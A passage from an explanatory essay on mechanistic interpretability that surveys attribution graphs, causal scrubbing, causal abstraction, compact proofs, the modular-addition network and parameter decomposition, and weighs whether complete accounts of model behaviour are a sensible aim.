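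The method has spread beyond its developers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes these graphs for models with public weights, and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

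### From one prompt to all prompts

Feature visualisation produces an optimised image that isn't tied to any input, but the image doesn't show what the network does with the feature. An attribution graph shows this by following the computation from the input to the output, but only for one token of one prompt, using error terms and attention patterns specific to that prompt.

Collecting more graphs doesn't automatically produce a general description. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. Someone has to decide which features in different graphs play the same role, and the researchers did this by hand.

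Reading the weights between features directly would avoid the need to choose prompts, as it did for the curve detectors. If feature s contributes the vector d_s^ℓ to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and feature t reads the direction e_t, the weight between them is

V_st = ( Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ ) · e_t

where the sum runs over the layers between them. This number is the same for every prompt. The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the largest weights came from features with no clear connection to games.

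The layer with directions for fur, wheels and text has the same problem on a small scale. A later unit that reads the fur direction has a weight of −1/2 from wheels, which has no effect when only wheels are present. But the weight would be the same if the network had learned to treat wheels as evidence against fur. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing which features occur together.

One solution is to study a narrow task, such as adding two numbers from 0 to 99, which has only 10,000 possible prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these prompts, most of the remaining weights made sense. For instance, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This is a general account of part of the mechanism, but few tasks have inputs that anyone can list completely.

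The other solution is to adjust each weight according to how often the two features are active together:

V′_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and E is an average over a dataset. A weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the average activation of s, weighted by the activation of t, is 20. This adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections for the game feature, but it can also make a tiny weight look important just because the two features are often active together.

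The adjustment also handles inhibition badly. If s always prevents t from activating, a_s a_t is always 0 and so is the adjusted weight, even though the original weight has a decisive effect. The adjustment also makes the result depend on a dataset, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid. V_st covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so it omits any influence that passes through attention.

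A more recent approach looks for regularities across many graphs without combining them into one circuit. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (2026) makes attribution graphs for the individual steps of a model's written reasoning and trains a classifier on the structure of the graphs. That structure was highly predictive of errors, so graphs for different inputs have enough in common to support predictions about new ones. However, a classifier can recognise a faulty graph without anyone knowing what the correct computation is, so its success is weaker evidence of understanding than the rebuilt curve detectors are.

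## What a complete account of behaviour would need

An account of a network is complete if someone can use it to predict the network's output for any input in a stated range, within a stated error. Write M(x) for the network's output, E(x) for the prediction from the account, X for the range of inputs and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs. The account is complete for X at error ε if

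D(M(x), E(x)) ≤ ε for every x in X

An account is complete in this sense only relative to a particular set of behaviours. One that is complete for sums of two numbers could be useless for everything else the network does.

### Six requirements

A complete account of behaviour needs a stated range of inputs and a test that compares the account with the network. The most direct test is substitution, which puts the explanation in place of the part it describes and measures how much the output changes.

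But the definition is too easy to satisfy. A copy of the network's weights predicts every output exactly, as does a list of every input with its output, if the range of inputs is small. The account therefore also has to be short enough for someone to use.

For most behaviours, nobody can write down a short rule directly, so we have to build the account from components. Together, the components have to account for all the activations, and we have to measure any remainder because whatever is missing could affect the output. We also need to know how each component responds across its whole range, since later layers receive its moderate activations as well as its highest ones. We need the connections too, because the same units can compute either AND or OR depending on how they are connected.

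| Requirement | Closest current method | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A stated range of inputs | Choosing a task small enough to list every input | Nobody can list all photographs or texts |
| Components that account for all the activations | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | The remainder can contain important information |
| Each component's response across its whole range | Sampling real inputs at every level of activation | It is slow and covers only the data sampled |
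| The connections between components | Reading weights, ablation and attribution graphs | Weights include interference, and each graph covers one prompt |
| A test by substitution | Replacing activations or weights and measuring the change | Average scores can hide rare failures |
| A short description | Working out the algorithm by hand | It has succeeded mainly on toy tasks |

Feature visualisation contributes mainly to the third requirement, and only at the top of the range. The impossibility theorems show that information about the top is not enough to determine the rest.

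The first requirement is hard to meet because even a small language model that accepts 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277 has about 10^2,407 possible full-length inputs. Researchers therefore usually define the range of inputs an account covers as a kind of data, such as ordinary web text, and test the account on a sample. This can show that the account works for most inputs of that kind, but not that it works for all of them.

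### Loss recovered

The simplest substitution test produces one number. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a dataset. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0. Removing one component raises the loss to 7.0, and putting an explanation in the component's place brings it down to 3.4. The loss recovered is

(7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0) = 3.6 / 4.0 = 90%

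The score depends on how much removing the component raises the loss. If a cruder removal method had raised it to 11.0, the same explanation would have scored 7.6/8.0, or 95%.

A high score can also hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Suppose an explanation matches the component everywhere except on one token in every 1,000, where the loss rises by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.01, from 3.0 to 3.01, so the explanation recovers 99.75% of the loss. If those tokens are the only ones on which the model does something dangerous, the explanation misses the behaviour an auditor was looking for.

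Errors can cancel out in a score based on average loss. An explanation that lowers the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and raises it by 0.5 on the other half scores 100%, though it gets every output wrong. Comparing the explanation's output with the network's on each input avoids this problem, but averaging the differences can still hide rare ones.

### Causal scrubbing

Measuring loss recovered requires a rule for what to substitute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives that rule from the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable, so the method swaps as many of them as the hypothesis allows and measures the loss.

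Take a network that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the two answers, and unit C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

1. D should matter only through its answer, which is "yes". Pick another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), and set out to rebuild D's activation for that input.
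2. A should matter only through whether the first number is greater than 3. Take A's activation from any input for which this is true, such as (9, 1, 2).
3. The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not greater than 3, so take B's activation from another input where that is so, such as (1, 2, 8).
4. Take C's activation from an input chosen at random.
5. Compute D and the output from these activations, and measure the loss.

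The activations now come from several unrelated inputs, but the output should still be "yes".

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) pass on the important information, with two checking that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checking that no closing bracket comes too early. Further claims described how the heads make these checks. The first claim recovered 88% of the performance when combined with an account of the first two heads, and 84% when combined with an account of the third instead. All the claims together recovered 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more ways to fail.

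Even a score of 88% may be less impressive than it sounds. The scale runs from the loss with randomly shuffled labels (0%) to the model's normal loss of 0.0003 (100%). If shuffled labels gave a loss of 1, a score of 88% would mean a loss of about 0.12, which is about 400 times the normal loss.

The second test was on induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised explanation, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes for the information, recovered 86%. A substitution test can therefore help improve an account that had seemed adequate.

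A false hypothesis can still pass the test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one a unit detects. A hypothesis can also score well because it omits something that harms the model's performance. Suppose two units add noise to the output, each with a variance of 1, and the noise is always identical. The variance of the sum is 4. If the hypothesis omits this link, the test can draw the two activations from different inputs, which lowers the variance to 2 and may improve the model's predictions. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

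### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the output unchanged, whereas interchange interventions make swaps that should change it predictably. Interchange interventions are the main tool of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for finding simple algorithms that are faithful to a network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The test has four steps:

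1. Guess which activations in the network hold S.
2. Choose two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).
3. Run the simple algorithm on the first input, but use the value of S from the second. The result is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the first input, overwrite the chosen activations with their values from the second, and see whether it also outputs 12.

The normal outputs for these inputs are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 is good evidence that the activations hold the first two numbers' sum and nothing about the third. Repeating the test on many pairs gives a percentage of correct predictions. The test is activation patching plus an algorithm that predicts the exact result.

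Relying on a guess in the first step is a weakness. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong guesses may miss a real causal structure. A failed test therefore rules out one way of matching the algorithm to the network, but not the algorithm itself. A successful test supports the account only for the kinds of input the researchers swapped.

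### Proofs about every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each network had one attention head and no MLP, and had to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

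The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input contains a 30 and three 29s, the 30 receives about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, so the output is usually correct even in close cases.

Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. The shorter proofs use what the researchers had learned about the network. Attention combines the contributions of the four numbers as a weighted average. So if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the final number and at most one other value, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³.

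Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions. For example, the matrix that controls attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, so a proof can keep that pattern and discard the rest. To remain valid, the proof must treat the discarded part as always causing the largest error it could.

| Type of proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Approximate operations |
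|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also simplify parts of the network | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks' accuracy is the same in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee changes. The gap between the two shows how much of the behaviour the explanation fails to cover. Networks whose attention matrix was closer to the simplified version also tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging such work, notes that the proof method can test explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity.

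The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks is that small errors build up. If 100 discarded terms can each shift a result by up to 1 in either direction, and they behave like independent noise, the total shift is typically no more than about 10. Without an explanation of why the errors partly cancel, a proof has to allow for a shift of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately and then multiplied them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

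### The modular-addition network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a complete account of a trained network. The network is a one-layer transformer trained to compute a + b modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one.

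The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, the first table of weights, converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
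3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough to identify the answer reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network studied in most detail uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by 8 would score only about 1.4.

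Several tests support this account. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely matched a simple formula at a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. The algorithm uses ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activations along those directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

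This account achieves a lower loss than the network itself, which suggests that the network does its task by this algorithm. But it also shows that the account isn't exact, because an exact one would reproduce the network's small mistakes. Together, the five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the logits.

The task also shows that predicting a network's outputs isn't enough to establish how it works. Once the network is accurate, the description "it adds the numbers modulo 113" predicts its answer almost every time but leaves out the sines and cosines. The longer account that includes them is useful because it also predicts what happens when someone removes a frequency.

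Later work showed that the account does not apply to every network that performs this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers using one of two algorithms, which they called "Clock" (the one above) and "Pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a single network can run several algorithms in parallel. Researchers therefore have to check the account for each trained network, even when the task is the same.

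The Fourier method above is specific to modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different solutions. A more abstract account covers more networks, but researchers still have to work out how each network implements the algorithm.

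### Decomposing the weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out their account by hand and expected larger models to need automated methods. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to automate the first step by dividing a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The components add up to the original weights, whereas a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces.

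The first version of the method was sensitive to its settings and took too much compute to use on any but very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less compute and showed that it better identified known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

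They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices of the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. Such a component measures how far the incoming activations point along V, and writes that multiple of U to the output. With V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 2), for example, the activations (3, 5) produce (0, 6). The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide each weight matrix into many such components, plus a small leftover.
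2. Train a second network to give every component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token.
3. Multiply each component by a number between g and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can be anything from fully present to absent.
4. Adjust the components so that the model's output hardly changes, both when these numbers are random and when an adversary picks them to do as much damage as possible.
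5. Penalise importance, so that each token depends on as few components as possible.

The fourth step is stricter than removing all the unimportant components at once. If one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both are important.

The stricter test, which leaves some of the other components in, also rules out inventing a separate component for every training input, each of which reproduces the right output on its own. Such a set of components would explain nothing about the network, but it would pass a test that removed all the other components. It fails the stricter test because the components left in interfere with the output.

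Local explanations might add up to a global one if components can be kept or removed in any combination. The components that explain one input and those that explain another would then still explain both when combined. Researchers could combine accounts of single inputs into accounts of narrow tasks, and those into an account of the whole model.

The decomposition ended up with 9,972 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its accuracy by asking how early in training the original model had reached the same loss:

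| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss of only 0.01 cancels the improvement from the last 18% of training. Expressing the increase as lost training is a stricter test than loss recovered because it compares the explanation with weaker versions of a working model rather than with a broken one.

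The decomposition also fails against an adversary given enough optimisation steps. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, but 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every adversary, since an adversary can exploit random noise that would never matter in practice. But they are unsure how much robustness is needed for local explanations to combine into a global one, or whether their decomposition has enough.

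In one case study, the number of components needed to explain a prediction depended heavily on the test used. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Fourteen components were sufficient to make this prediction on their own, but 158 were needed when an adversary controlled the rest. The smaller set failed completely under this stricter test, so an account based on it would have omitted most of the computation.

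Even for the 158 components, the attribution graph doesn't give the functions that connect them, so nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone. The full set of 9,972 components forms about 50 million pairs, while the model has only about 28 million weights outside its embedding table. Unless most of the connections turn out to be negligible, a full list of them would be longer than the weights it was supposed to explain.

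Applying the method to larger models has so far meant relaxing these requirements. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each weight component to a learned activation feature and train the components to reproduce the output of one weight matrix instead of the whole model. They tested this on a single matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

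On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a judge model shown examples of what activated one of Cao and colleagues' components could pick out an intruder, an example that didn't belong, 62% of the time. For components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the figure was 20%, no better than chance. But Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that components be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to expect explanations based on them to add up to an account of the whole model.

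### Is completeness a sensible aim?

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue a complete account of a large model. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, treats the shortcomings of current methods as problems to solve. It calls for conceptual and practical improvements to the methods, and for more work on how to apply them to particular goals. Sharkey also helped develop parameter decomposition.

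In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have failed to give insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They doubt that the workings of a very large model can be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp, and they favour studying its higher-level properties, as scientists do with other complex systems.

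This is an objection to the sixth requirement, a short description. The experiments above are consistent with it but don't prove it. Shorter proofs guaranteed less, and smaller sets of components predicted less well, but those trade-offs depend on the method, and a better choice of components could improve them. The modular-addition network, for example, also looked like a large table of numbers until researchers found the sines and cosines it uses.

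Some of the scepticism comes from people who built the tests. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later commented on Redwood Research's post that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. He considered the method's negative results its main contribution and wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations. Another researcher replied that the modular-addition account had held up well under causal scrubbing. This supports the method but doesn't contradict his claim about larger models.

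Nanda, who was first author on the modular-addition study, has also changed his aims. The interpretability team he now leads at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team chooses problems it considers critical to making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model notices that it is being tested, in which steering the activations worked better than more complex methods. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in July 2025, described the more modest hope of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That would miss about a fifth of them at any given moment, so other safety methods would have to cover the gaps.

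*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post criticising this position, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it leads to understanding. A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the DeepMind team's post, argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. That is a reason to fund some research without a clear application, but it doesn't show that this particular research will succeed.

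Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this aim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore a well-defined question. If they are right, this faithfulness is worth measuring even when current explanations score badly. A faithful explanation could still be very long, as Hendrycks and Hiscott expect.

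The pragmatic approach is the better guide to whether a tool is useful today, but it can't show that a model has no other important behaviour. A tool can do well on every chosen task and still miss behaviour that none of them tests. Ruling out such behaviour requires a claim about a whole range of inputs, though the range need not include every possible input. Gross and colleagues made such a claim for 16.8 million inputs to a network with one attention head, but nobody has yet done the same for even a narrow behaviour of a large language model.
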